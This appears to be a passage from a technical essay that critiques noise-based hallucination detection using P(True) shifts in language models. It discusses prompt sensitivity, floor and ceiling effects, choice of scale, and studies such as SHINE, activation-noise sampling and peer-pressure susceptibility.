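Xia and colleagues tested ten confidence measures, including P(True), on 11 language models. They worded the instruction in ten ways, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question", and compared scores only when the answers kept the same meaning. The standard deviation of P(True) across the wordings averaged 0.05 on SciQ, a set of science questions, and 0.07 on PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure subjects. P(True) is thus fairly stable for a confidence score, but the variation is not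 negligible for a method that depends on small differences.

Larger changes to the prompt can have much larger effects. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open-weight models on four datasets and measured the likelihood of each answer's tokens in different contexts. The average score was 0.149 when the answer followed a bare question and 0.732 when it followed the original request for a best guess and a probability. The average AUROC rose from 57% to 76%, and it rose in all 20 combinations of model and dataset.

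Most of this came from changing the instruction. When Kim and Kang kept the plain question and only moved the word "Answer:" from the user's message to the start of the model's reply, the average AUROC fell only from 57% to 55%. Their study measured answer likelihood instead of P(True), and a new instruction is a bigger change than one stylistic sentence. But the AUROC would not have changed if the new context had added the same bias to every answer. At least for answer likelihood, then, the error can change with the context, and subtracting one reading from another does not cancel an error that differs between them.

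Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, found that combining several wordings of a question helps. They asked GPT-3.5 the first 1,000 questions in TriviaQA's validation set and measured how much its answers varied in meaning. This measure had an AUROC of 79.0% with six answers to a single wording and 84.9% with one answer to each of six paraphrases. For the chat version of Llama 2, with 12 answers per question, the AUROC rose from 79.2% to 83.6%, but for the base version it rose only from 87.5% to 88.1%.

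These results suggest that a single wording adds its own error to a model's apparent confidence, particularly in chat models. Averaging readings reduces this error, but subtracting one from another increases it. If two readings of P(True) have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.07, as on PopQA, their average has an error of about 0.05 and their difference has an error of about 0.10. Shifts of 0.10 would then be common even if the noise affected true and false answers in the same way.

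Measured calibration also depends on how the probability is defined. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, tested five small instruction-tuned models on five benchmarks with five prompts each. They compared the raw probability of the model's chosen answer label with the same probability divided by the total for all valid labels. Switching between the two changed the expected calibration error by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when they used one consistent rule to identify the model's answer. In the most extreme case, dividing by the total reduced the error from 0.891 to 0.066.

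The differences were largest for prompts that included worked examples or asked for step-by-step reasoning. These prompts often moved probability onto other tokens. A noise sentence could do the same, and a detector that used the raw probability of "True" would count the resulting drop as a sign of knowledge.

### How well P(True) separates true answers from false ones

Yona and colleagues use "discrimination gap" for the difference between how well models can separate their correct answers from their errors and how well they would need to. They conjecture that models may lack the information to close this gap. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 85%, the top of the range they found in published results, would have to withhold about 28% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. Making the same cut while withholding less than 5% of correct answers would require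 an AUROC of at least 95%.

Yona and colleagues also discuss the opposing view, that models represent the truth internally and researchers need better ways to extract it. They doubt this holds for every obscure fact, partly because detectors trained on internal states often generalise poorly to new data. The most defensible version of the noise argument works only if the opposing view is at least partly right, because it assumes that the model's internal judgment is sound even though its P(True) is biased.

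Recent results for P(True) vary by task. In Xia and colleagues' study, P(True) ranked answers better on PopQA than on SciQ, with average AUROCs of 80% and 73% across 11 models, even though its calibration error was higher on PopQA (0.33 versus 0.15). *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports much weaker discrimination on questions about tables, with AUROCs between 51% and 61% for three models. For Gemini, P(True) reached only 51% but verbalized confidence reached 81%, so a low AUROC for P(True) doesn't mean that a model has no usable information about its errors.

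Srey and colleagues' results suggest a simpler improvement that requires no noise or training. On their true and false statements, the raw probability of "True" had an average AUROC of 59%. Dividing it by the combined probability of "True" and "False" raised the average to 69% and the English score from 62% to 74%. Luo and colleagues left out this division when they tested plain P(True), so some of the weakness they found may come from how they calculated P(True).

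## When the model is unsure before the noise is added

If P(True) starts low, it can't drop far, even when the answer is correct. Suppose the model correctly answers an obscure question, but P(True) starts at 0.15. Noise could lower it by at most 0.15, which is below the threshold of 0.20 from the worked example, so the detector would label the answer a hallucination.

Statisticians call this a floor effect. Answers whose P(True) starts very close to 1 have the opposite problem, a ceiling effect. A P(True) of 0.9999 has a logit of 9.2, and noise that lowers the logit by 4 reduces P(True) to 0.995, a drop of 0.005. If P(True) starts at 0.50, lowering the logit by 0.1 reduces it by 0.025.

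Many chat models produce probabilities this extreme. In *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) had models from five providers answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter. Many of the instruction-tuned models, though not Mistral's, put nearly all the probability on one letter, so their confidence hardly varied from question to question. P(True) is also the probability of a label, so it may take very strong noise to lower it visibly in these models.

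Software can also cause the floor. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, examined lm-polygraph, an open-source library of confidence measures whose default P(True) is the probability that the model's reply starts with the word "True". Three Qwen3 models usually started with an answer letter or a bracketed label instead. On 500 MMLU questions, the median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each model, so noise had almost no room to lower P(True). Dividing the probability of "True" by the total for "True" and "False" raised the average AUROC from about chance to 66% on MMLU, and from below 50% to 86% on TriviaQA.

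This division does not help if the probabilities come from the wrong place in the reply. *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?* (2026) notes that some models start with formatting, and reasoning models start with a marker that opens their thinking. One of its versions of P(True) therefore finds the first "true" or "false" in the reply and uses the probability there.

### How the noise changes the ranking

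Away from these extremes, the drop depends on the starting probability and how the noise acts. The table compares three simple kinds of noise.

| Starting probability | Drop if noise resets P(True) to 0.10 | Drop if noise halves P(True) | Drop if noise lowers the logit by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.495 | 0.017 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.475 | 0.075 |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.250 | 0.231 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.100 | 0.116 |

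Halving every probability leaves the ranking unchanged, as noted earlier. Resetting every probability to the same low value does too, provided none starts below it, because each drop is then the starting probability minus a constant. In both cases, running the model a second time adds no information to the ranking.

Lowering every logit by 1 changes which answer drops further. The answer that starts at 0.50 now drops three times as far as the one that starts at 0.95. If every true answer started at 0.95 and every false one at 0.50, the AUROC would be 100% for plain P(True) and 0% for the shift.

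This problem did not arise in the worked example because the invented noise lowered the logit by 2.00 for Campbell-Bannerman and by only 0.26 for the dissertation title. If both logits had fallen by 1, P(True) would have dropped by 0.13 for the prime minister and 0.20 for the title, so the detector would have labelled the real prime minister a hallucination and the invented title true.

For a small fall in the logit, *d*, the drop is approximately

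ΔP ≈ d × p(1 − p)

where p is the starting probability. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 0.50, 0.048 at 0.95 and 0.010 at 0.99. Stronger noise moves the point of greatest sensitivity upwards. When every logit falls by 1, the largest drop is from 0.62 to 0.38. Below a starting probability of 0.62, the drop ranks answers as P(True) does, and above 0.62 it ranks them in reverse.

The logit of an answer that starts at 0.95 must fall by about 2.0 to match the coin-flip answer's 0.231 drop in probability, and the logit of one that starts at 0.99 must fall by about 3.4. The shift can therefore identify confidently known answers only if the noise lowers their logits at least two or three times as much as it lowers those of uncertain answers.

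Some evidence suggests that much of a prompt's effect is the same for every question. *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) paired 12 prompt templates that had the same meaning with 500 questions from each of several datasets. In models with up to 4 billion parameters, the template typically influenced the logits more than the question did. A noise sentence that worked like a template would move many logits by similar amounts. However, Liu and Chu measured the logits of answers instead of P(True), and a template changes more of the input than one added sentence does.

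Other results suggest that answers shift more when the model is unsure. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) reports that models were more likely to follow misleading information in the prompt when they stated lower confidence, although the correlation was close to zero for Claude.

In *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) tested this kind of sensitivity with physics problems. They wrote four versions of each problem that differed only in an irrelevant detail, and used computer algebra to prove that the detail could not affect the answer. In one kinetic energy problem, they changed the laboratory's floor area from 10 to 80 square metres. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models Luo and colleagues use, correctly answered 36 joules every time, but the probability of that answer fell by almost two thirds.

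When irrelevant details were added to 140 physics problems, the model's log-probability for the correct answer fell by at least 0.5 on half of them. A classifier that used only the spread of the model's next-token probabilities predicted which ones with an AUROC of 73%. The model was also often less likely to get these problems right. This is the opposite of what the noise argument requires, at least for this kind of noise in physics problems.

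### Correct answers that start low

Recent measurements suggest that the floor effect matters, because correct answers often start with a low probability. In *Reinforcement Inference* (2026), DeepSeek-v3.2 answered 12,032 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. The average probability of its chosen answer was 0.554 when that answer was right and 0.249 when it was wrong.

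If noise lowered both of these logits by 1, the probabilities would drop by 0.240 and 0.140. The correct answer would drop further, as Luo and colleagues predict, but only because it started closer to 0.62. The starting probabilities were already enough to tell the two answers apart.

Uncertainty expressed in words shows a similar pattern. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 11.1% of their right answers and 24.7% of their wrong ones. Still, a detector that treated every hedged answer as a hallucination would be wrong about 36% of them. The presence and strength of hedging separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 56%.

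Uncertainty predicts errors much better in some models than in others. *When an LLM Is Apprehensive About Its Answers* (Sychev, Goncharov and colleagues, 2025) measured the entropy of each answer on MMLU-Pro. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. It predicted errors with an AUROC of 52% for a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model and 77% for a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model.

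Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues generally found no clear separation between the P(True) that models gave to correct and incorrect answers. They also found that some incorrect answers had a P(True) near zero when presented as the user's, but as high as 0.60 when presented as the model's own. Because P(True) cannot fall below zero, the choice of role alone can raise the largest possible drop for a false answer from almost nothing to 0.60.

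A correct answer can start with a low probability even when the model knows it, for example because the question has several correct answers. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), LLaMA-3.1-70B-Instruct became more accurate as the number of correct answers grew, while its confidence fell on most of the measures tested. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) found that when models chose from a list with several correct options, the highest and lowest probabilities they gave to those options differed by 55 to 74 percentage points on average.

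A low confidence score can also come from a model's phrasing. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V3.1 answering a question about how to bring on a sneeze. The model correctly and consistently chose looking into sunlight, but it added phrases such as "I think", so a method that scores hedges gave the answer low confidence.

Other correct answers are lucky guesses. *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* (2025) points out that educated guesses are often correct even though the model is uncertain. If the aim were to detect whether the model knows the answer, a small drop would be the right result for a guess. But Luo and colleagues label answers by whether they match a reference answer, so every lucky guess with a small drop counts as a detector error.

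### What the absolute value hides

The shift counts rises in P(True) as well as drops, so noise can make a fabrication look like a known answer. Suppose the model treats "or so the old schoolbooks would have it" as evidence that the invented dissertation title is genuine, and P(True) rises from 0.40 to 0.75. The shift is 0.35, the same as for the Campbell-Bannerman answer, where P(True) dropped from 0.90 to 0.55, so the detector would label both answers true.

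Extra text sometimes raises confidence. In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models a passage that supported the correct answer, then repeated the questions with two more passages added. Average stated confidence rose when the added passages were irrelevant or were on topic but did not answer the question. It stayed about the same when they supported a wrong answer. The models answered again each time, so the experiment does not directly test P(True) for a fixed answer.

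In *Reasoning Shift* (2026), models on average stated higher confidence in the same partial solution when the prompt contained other material. In *Lost in the Noise* (2026), by contrast, adding up to ten misleading distractors steadily increased the entropy of the models' answers, which indicates lower confidence. An experimenter therefore can't assume that noise will lower P(True).

### True and false answers with high and low starts

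The next table shows what the detector does if the noise mostly lowers probabilities, as Luo and colleagues intend. The threshold is again 0.20.

| Answer (all figures invented) | P(True) before and after noise | Shift | Detector's verdict | Correct verdict? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, starts high | 0.90 → 0.55 | 0.35 | True | Yes |
| True, starts low | 0.15 → 0.05 | 0.10 | Hallucination | No |
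| False, starts high | 0.90 → 0.60 | 0.30 | True | No |
| False, starts low | 0.40 → 0.34 | 0.06 | Hallucination | Yes |

A detector that labelled an answer true whenever its starting probability was above 0.50 would give the same four verdicts. Adding noise would improve on plain P(True) only if it moved true and false answers differently even when they started at the same level. For answers that start high, the noise would have to lower P(True) more for known facts than for firmly held misconceptions. For answers that start low, it would probably have to raise P(True) more for correct answers than for false ones, which is not part of Luo and colleagues' argument.

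### Keeping the sign and changing the scale

The experimenter can easily avoid the absolute value by subtracting P(True) after the noise from P(True) before it and keeping the sign. The rise for the dissertation title then counts as −0.35 instead of 0.35. Mishra and colleagues use a signed measure so that a problem on which the model becomes more confident does not count as sensitive.

Tong, Bai and colleagues (2026) show in *When the Wrong Key Wins* that the size of a change can reveal little without its direction. They asked models to choose between two people who fitted parts of a description, and measured how strongly each model preferred one name to the other. Neutralising a keyword in the question changed this preference by similar amounts for wrong and correct answers, averaging 0.453 and 0.500 respectively. But removing a misleading keyword can move the model towards the correct name,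 while removing the keyword behind a correct answer tends to leave the model undecided.

Tong and colleagues therefore remove an influential keyword and retest the others. For Llama 3.1 8B, a classifier trained on the resulting pattern of changes reached an AUROC of 91% on questions where they had confirmed that the model had the relevant knowledge. The AUROC was 79% on the full dataset, which includes questions where the model lacked that knowledge.

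A signed change in probability is still limited because a probability can't fall below 0 or rise above 1. Measuring the fall in logits removes these limits and cancels any constant preference for "True". If noise lowers every logit by 1, all answers get the same score and the AUROC is 50%, which is correct because such noise doesn't help separate true answers from false ones. But logits magnify tiny changes in probability near 0 and 1. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.999 lowers the logit by 2.3, as much as a fall from 0.50 to 0.09.

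Log-probabilities cannot replace logits because they make uncertain answers look more sensitive even when the noise affects all logits equally. When the logit falls by 1, the log-probability falls by 0.017 for an answer that starts at a probability of 0.99, by 0.620 for one that starts at 0.50, and by 0.865 for one that starts at 0.20. This effect could explain part of the pattern that Mishra and colleagues found.

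The choice of scale can reverse a result. In *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression*, Joo, Min and colleagues (2025) asked text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, 1,000 questions from the HotpotQA dataset. They then started the model's reply with a phrase such as "I am not sure but it could be" and compared the average log-probability per token of the old and new answers. With this phrase, the average fell by 0.112 when the original answer was true and by 0.173 when it was false.

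The true answers started at an average log-probability of −0.128 and the false ones at −0.280, or probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.76. In logits, these averages fall by about 0.69 for true answers and 0.57 for false ones, so the true answers now appear more sensitive. The conversion is rough because it uses averages, and the model could give a different answer after the phrase. Still, a claim that one group is more sensitive to noise means little unless the scale is given.

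### Comparing answers with the same starting probability

The sign of the shift does not show whether it adds information to P(True), and neither does measuring it in logits. If noise resets every probability to the same value, or halves them all, the fall in logits still ranks answers exactly as their starting probabilities did. A higher overall AUROC would not prove that the noise added information either. If noise lowered every logit by 1, the fall in each answer's probability would depend only on its starting probability. Ranking answers by that fall would still change their order, and the new order could be better if the model was badly overconfident.

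A more direct test is to compare only answers with nearly the same starting probability, such as those between 0.85 and 0.95. Under each of the three kinds of noise in the first table, answers that start at the same probability drop by the same amount, so the AUROC within a narrow enough group would be 50%. An AUROC reliably above 50% would mean that the drop provides information that the starting P(True) does not.

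*Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses this design for a different pair of signals. It sorts answers into three groups by how uncertain one model appears, then checks whether disagreement with other models separates right answers from wrong ones within each group. In the most confident group, disagreement was higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but the difference shrank as the first model's uncertainty increased. A noise detector could also be useful at only some levels of initial uncertainty, and a single overall AUROC would not show this.

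An experimenter can train one classifier on the starting probability alone and another on both the starting probability and the shift. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) provides a baseline for answer likelihood. With older RedPajama models and equal numbers of right and wrong answers, a threshold on the answer's average log-probability classified 76% of answers correctly on TriviaQA, 70% on CoQA and 64% on NQ-Open, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding information about how often words appeared in the training data raised a small decision tree's accuracy on TriviaQA only from 77.3% to 78.1%.

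Small gains are hard to establish without many labelled answers. Mishra and colleagues compared a classifier that used the model's internal state with one that used only entropy. Their AUROCs were 76% and 73%, respectively. With 135 problems, the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −7 to +14 percentage points, so the researchers could not tell which classifier was better.

### Averaging over several noise prompts

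The effect of a noise sentence may depend on its wording. In Joo and colleagues' experiment on HotpotQA, "It must be" lowered the log-probability by 0.132 for true answers and 0.112 for false ones. With "I am not sure but it could be", false answers fell more than true ones, so an experiment with only one phrase could have supported either conclusion. Averaged over all four phrases, the log-probability fell by 0.146 for true answers and 0.160 for false ones.

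Some indirect evidence also suggests that variety helps a trained detector. *PARALLAX* (2026) describes a classifier that compares a model's internal states for a response and a corrupted copy of it. Training on four kinds of corruption, such as swapped names and altered numbers, gave an AUROC of 71.0% on TruthfulQA with Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 67.2% for the best single kind.

The experimenter should average the signed shifts and take the absolute value afterwards, if at all. If the probability rises by 0.10 with one added sentence and falls by 0.10 with another, the signed shifts average to zero. Averaging their absolute values instead gives 0.10, which makes random variation look like sensitivity.

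Averaging over noise prompts can reduce the error only so far, because every shift uses the same starting reading. In the earlier example, where each reading had an error of 0.07, a single shift had an error of about 0.10. Averaging over four prompts reduces it to 0.08, but no number of prompts can bring it below 0.07. To go lower, the experimenter also has to average the starting probability over several wordings of the true-or-false question, and use the same wordings after the noise.

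## Whether the noise hides evidence or only changes the wording

Averaging over several noise prompts helps only if they all shift the model's probabilities in the same way. Noise that hides evidence should affect known and fabricated answers in the opposite way from noise that changes only the wording.

Luo and colleagues argue that hiding the evidence lowers the probability of a known answer but barely affects that of a fabricated one. Changing only the wording should have the opposite effect, because a known answer keeps its support, while a guess depends on little besides the wording.

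Suppose that the logit of P(True) is the sum of the support from evidence, E, and the influence of the wording, W:

logit = E + W

Suppose E is 3 for a known answer and 0 for a guess, and W starts at 0 for both. Noise that hides 80% of the evidence multiplies E by 0.2. Noise that changes the wording does not change E and, in this example, lowers W by 1.

| Noise (all figures invented) | Known answer | Drop | Guess | Drop |
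|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hides 80% of the evidence | 0.953 → 0.646 | 0.307 | 0.500 → 0.500 | 0 |
| Changes the wording | 0.953 → 0.881 | 0.072 | 0.500 → 0.269 | 0.231 |

A large drop therefore marks the known answer if the noise hides evidence, and the guess if the noise changes the wording.

Real noise probably hides some evidence and also changes the wording. If it lowers W by 1 and also hides part of the evidence, the known answer drops further than the guess only when the noise hides more than about 35% of the evidence. The exact figure means little, because evidence and wording surely interact in a real model. But an experimenter still needs to know how much evidence the noise hides before treating a drop as a sign of knowledge.

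### Noise on the subject of the question

The detector that best fits the argument about hidden evidence is SHINE. Lee, Hsu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Probing LLM Hallucination from Within*, a later version of their paper on adding random noise to a subject's embeddings. They distinguish fabricated answers from aligned answers, which agree with the model's knowledge, and misaligned answers, which contradict it.

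Their pilot used LLaMA2-13B-Chat's answers to questions about real and invented things, such as which medical conditions the drug Mucinex treats. Answers about real things were classed as aligned or misaligned, and those about invented things as fabricated. The researchers identified the subject's name by hand and added Gaussian noise (random numbers from a bell curve) to its embeddings wherever the name appeared. The noise was three times as large as the embeddings' usual variation, as in Meng and colleagues' experiment. They then recalculated the next-token probabilities for the same answer, repeating this ten times with new random numbers.

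They measured the effect in two ways. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all the tokens in the vocabulary before and after the noise:

KL = Σ P(t) × ln(P(t) / P′(t))

Here P(t) is the probability of token t without noise, P′(t) is its probability with noise, and the sum covers every token. The divergence is zero if the noise changes nothing, and it has no upper limit. For example, if there are only two tokens and their probabilities change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.5 and 0.5, the divergence is 0.37. The other measure is the change in the probability of the token that actually appears in the answer, which is negative if the probability falls.

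| Type of answer (12 of each) | Mean KL divergence | Mean change in token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 0.92 | −0.16 |
| Misaligned | 1.36 | +0.03 |
| Fabricated | 0.21 | −0.03 |

The results were consistent with the argument. The divergence was more than four times as large for aligned answers as for fabricated ones, and the tokens in aligned answers lost about five times as much probability. In the aligned answer about Mucinex, the noise strongly affected the predictions for "respiratory" and "sinus", the words that depend most on knowing what the drug does.

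Misaligned answers are a problem for the argument because they had the largest divergence even though they were false. A detector that treated a large divergence as a sign of truth would rank them above the true answers. The direction of the change does separate the two groups, but an absolute value would discard it. In the misaligned answer about Mucinex, the tokens in "fever, and toothaches" became more probable under noise. The model's knowledge of the drug had apparently been making those tokens less probable, and the noise weakened that effect.

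Twelve answers per group is a small sample, and all the fabricated ones were about invented things. Answers about a real but obscure person might behave differently, because the model could still have some associations with the name. A floor effect could also explain part of the difference in token probability. The divergence covers the whole vocabulary and has no such floor, so it is the better evidence here.

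### How well SHINE detects fabrications

In the full version of SHINE, language-processing software finds the names and noun phrases in the question, so nobody has to mark the subject by hand. SHINE adds more noise to the phrases that receive more of the model's attention, then averages the KL divergence over the most affected tokens in the answer. Lee and colleagues call this average the Model Knowledge Score, and SHINE classifies an answer as fabricated if its score falls below a threshold.

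SHINE labels each remaining answer aligned if the token probability clearly drops and misaligned if it clearly rises. When the change is close to zero, SHINE uses SelfCheckGPT, an existing method that generates more answers and checks whether they agree with the original. The final results therefore depend on SelfCheckGPT as well as on the noise.

SHINE also adds less noise to names to which the model assigns low probability. For a two-token name, it multiplies the noise by 0.67 if the model gave the second token a probability of 0.37, but by only 0.20 if that probability was 0.0003. The less probable name in this example gets less than a third as much noise, which by itself lowers the score. The full tests therefore can't prove that fabricated answers are less sensitive to the same noise, although the pilot used equal noise and still found a difference.

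Across three models and two datasets, SHINE identified between 83% and 98% of fabricated answers and mislabelled between 6% and 21% of aligned answers as fabricated. On questions about real and invented concepts, it detected 91% of LLaMA2's fabricated answers, compared with 18% for SelfCheckGPT. Lee and colleagues attribute the difference to models repeatedly giving the same fabricated answer, which a consistency check misclassifies as knowledge.

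This advantage almost disappears on ordinary trivia. On TriviaQA, SHINE's average accuracy was between 86% and 93% for four models, and in every case it was less than one percentage point above SelfCheckGPT's. Questions about things that don't exist are probably the easiest case for a test of whether the model knows the subject.

SHINE caught some errors on TriviaQA that the other methods missed. When asked "Melanie Molitor is the mom of which tennis world No 1?", LLaMA2 answered "Serena Williams" all ten times. The correct answer is Martina Hingis. None of the other methods Lee and colleagues tested flagged this answer, but its Model Knowledge Score was only 0.0369, far below the threshold of about 1. Adding noise to the names in the question hardly changed the model's predictions, so the answer probably didn't come from anything the model knew about Molitor.

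### Disturbances that leave the evidence in place

In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025) start from the opposite expectation, treating an answer that stays the same under small disturbances as evidence that the model knows it. They add noise to the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute as they process the text, rather than to the prompt, so the question and any evidence in it stay intact.

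Their reasoning is that training on a limited amount of text could have produced many slightly different models. Adding a little noise imitates one of these alternatives and takes little compute. Most of the alternatives should give the same answer if the training text clearly supported it, but their answers may all differ if it didn't.

Liu and colleagues first tested this with Llama-2-7B-chat on 1,319 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset. They added random numbers between 0 and 0.07 to activations in the upper layers and generated ten answers to each problem. The model always chose its most probable next token, so only the noise could make the answers differ. The researchers calculated the entropy of the ten final answers, which is zero if all ten agree and 0.61 if they split seven to three. Entropy tended to be higher when the most common answer was wrong.

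Liu and colleagues combine this noise with random sampling of tokens. For Llama-2-7B-chat on GSM8K, the combination had an AUROC of 76%, compared with 72% for sampling alone. Across six models, adding noise improved the AUROC by 2 to 7 percentage points on GSM8K, but by at most 1.9 points on TriviaQA, and for one model by only 0.02. The evidence that hallucinations are less stable is therefore stronger for multi-step maths than for recalled facts. Liu and colleagues suggest that uncertainty accumulates over the steps of a long solution.

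Noise in the activations could also hide evidence if it were strong enough, because it can damage the model's processing of the whole prompt. The noise in this experiment was evidently too weak to do that, since the model's accuracy on GSM8K was 23.6% without it and 24.1% with it, so the model mostly kept its correct answers. In SHINE's full tests, by contrast, the noise could be up to ten times as large as the embeddings' usual variation, and it was added directly to the names and noun phrases in the question. The meaning of a large change therefore depends partly on where the noise is added and how strong it is.

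Liu and colleagues also shuffled the worked examples in the prompt, which preserves its meaning. With Llama-3.2-3B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 77.4% to 78.3% with shuffling, to 78.5% with activation noise and to 79.2% with both. On GSM8K, shuffling alone lowered the AUROC from 76.5% to 76.1%. The improvement on TriviaQA fits the results of Cox and colleagues, who found that hallucinations were easier to detect when they reworded the question.

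### How much an irrelevant sentence changes a probability

Even a well-supported judgment may shift slightly when the wording changes. Dixon (2026), in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities*, gave two small OpenAI models evidence about artificial scenarios with three possible states. Because the scenarios were artificial, Dixon could calculate the correct probability of each state and check whether the models' probabilities changed when they should.

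Adding an irrelevant administrative sentence shifted the models' probabilities by an average total variation distance of 0.047 for one model and 0.072 for the other. This distance is the largest change in the probability of any set of outcomes. Dixon also replaced one piece of evidence with the alternative that would change the correct probabilities most, which shifted the models' probabilities by 0.174 and 0.258. The irrelevant sentence had more than a quarter of the effect of replacing the evidence, although the test used only 12 scenarios per model and the estimates are imprecise.

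The order of the text mattered too. After some calibration, Dixon compared the models' estimates before and after changes that preserved all the information. When the text was paraphrased, the estimates stayed within a preset margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. When the evidence was moved ahead of the definitions of the possible states, the estimates stayed within the margin in only 70.8% and 81.3% of cases.

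Dixon didn't compare true answers with hallucinations, so these results don't show whose probabilities would shift more. They do suggest that an irrelevant sentence can shift an answer's probability by several percentage points. A shift of 0.05 after a noise sentence is therefore weak evidence that the sentence obscured information the model had.

### Noise that supplies misleading evidence

A noise prompt can also add evidence for a different answer. This leaves the original evidence in place but changes the meaning of the input, and even answers that had seemed completely stable can change.

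In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct answered correctly in all 30 attempts. They added a conversation in which several simulated AI peers gave the same plausible but wrong answer. The model's accuracy fell from 100% to 33.8%. For example, it had always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, but switched to Jacob Palis when the peers named him.

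This kind of noise would probably sharply lower P(True) for many known answers, as Luo and colleagues predict for their own noise. But the drop would mostly reflect how easily a suggestion changes the model's output. To find out which facts hold up, Xu and colleagues tested whether the model could also correctly answer related questions, about eight per fact, such as where a person worked or what must follow if the answer is true.

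They combine the results in a score called Neighbor-Consistency Belief:

score = p₀ × (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ)^(1/m)

Here p₀ is how often the model answers the original question correctly, and p₁ to pₘ are the same rates for the m related questions. Suppose the model always gets the original question right and answers three related questions correctly 100%, 90% and 40% of the time. The score is then the cube root of 0.36, or 0.71.

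In one example, the researchers asked the model which queen helped found the Queen's Medical Center in Hawaii. It always correctly answered Queen Emma, but when asked whether Emma is remembered as the founder of a hospital in Hawaii, it answered no. The researchers then showed it another participant's answer, which stated only that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom, and the model changed its answer to Queen Victoria. The added statement was true but irrelevant, so noise can mislead a model without containing a falsehood.

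In the main experiments, Xu and colleagues again used facts that the models had answered correctly every time, and compared the highest-scoring 35% with the lowest-scoring 35%. Under peer pressure, four models' accuracy fell to 81–88% on the high-scoring facts and 71–77% on the low-scoring ones. These drops are much smaller than the one in the pilot, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

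The facts that resisted the noise also tended to be more popular and easier. When another language model rated popularity from 1 to 10, the median was about 7 for the high-scoring group and 4 for the low-scoring group. The score may therefore partly measure how familiar a subject is. Either way, the model's best-established knowledge changed least. A detector that treated a large drop in probability as a sign of knowledge would give the highest ratings to facts the model knew less securely.

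### Which subjects are easiest to influence

Xu and colleagues tested only answers that were originally correct. An earlier study, *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* by Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), compared subjects that could have appeared in a model's training data with subjects that could not have. It also provided two formal measures of influence.

The persuasion score measures how much a particular context changes the model's answers to a question. If c is the context, q is the question and A stands for the possible answers, the score is

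persuasion(c, q) = KL(p(A | c, q) ‖ p(A | q))

This is the KL divergence between the answer probabilities with the context and those without it. A score of zero means that the context had no effect. The susceptibility score is the average persuasion score over many contexts, weighted by how likely each context is:

susceptibility(q) = Σ p(c) × persuasion(c, q)

Susceptibility measures how easily added text in general can change the model's answers about a subject. If three equally likely contexts have persuasion scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0, the susceptibility is their average, 0.4.

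Du and colleagues tested 122 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or official language, each with 50 real names, 50 invented names and 600 contexts. A typical context stated an answer, such as "The capital of [place] is [city]." In a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real names were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of fact with open-ended questions, and for 61 with yes-or-no questions. Susceptibility also tended to be lower when a name and its correct answer appeared together more often in the training text, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

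Du and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both compared real names with invented ones, using KL divergence to measure how much a model's answers changed. Answers about invented names often changed more than answers about real names when Du and colleagues added statements to the prompt, but they changed less when Lee and colleagues obscured the names with noise. This is not a controlled comparison, because the studies used different models and put the two distributions in the KL formula in opposite orders, but it is good evidence that the type of noise can determine which group of answers changes more.

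Tone also mattered for yes-or-no questions. Contexts beginning with "Definitely" were more persuasive than plain statements for most of these questions, but for few of the open-ended ones. Du and colleagues suspect the word may simply make the model more likely to output "Yes". P(True) comes from a similar two-way choice, so a noise sentence might raise it by sounding certain or lower it by sounding doubtful, whatever the answer.

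A misleading passage may change a model's answer without making the model less confident. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) rewrote supporting passages for 3,000 questions so that they pointed to wrong answers. They looked at questions that three models mostly answered correctly without a passage and mostly incorrectly with the misleading one. The models' uncertainty on these questions stayed low or fell when they were given the misleading passage.

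Zhou and colleagues calculated uncertainty from the size of the raw token scores. Adding the same amount to every score would lower this measure without changing the probabilities, so their result doesn't prove that the wrong answers were more probable than the original ones had been. It does show why an experimenter should track the probability of one fixed answer before and after adding noise, since someone who compares only overall uncertainty can mistake a complete change of answer for stability.

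### Testing dependence and stability together

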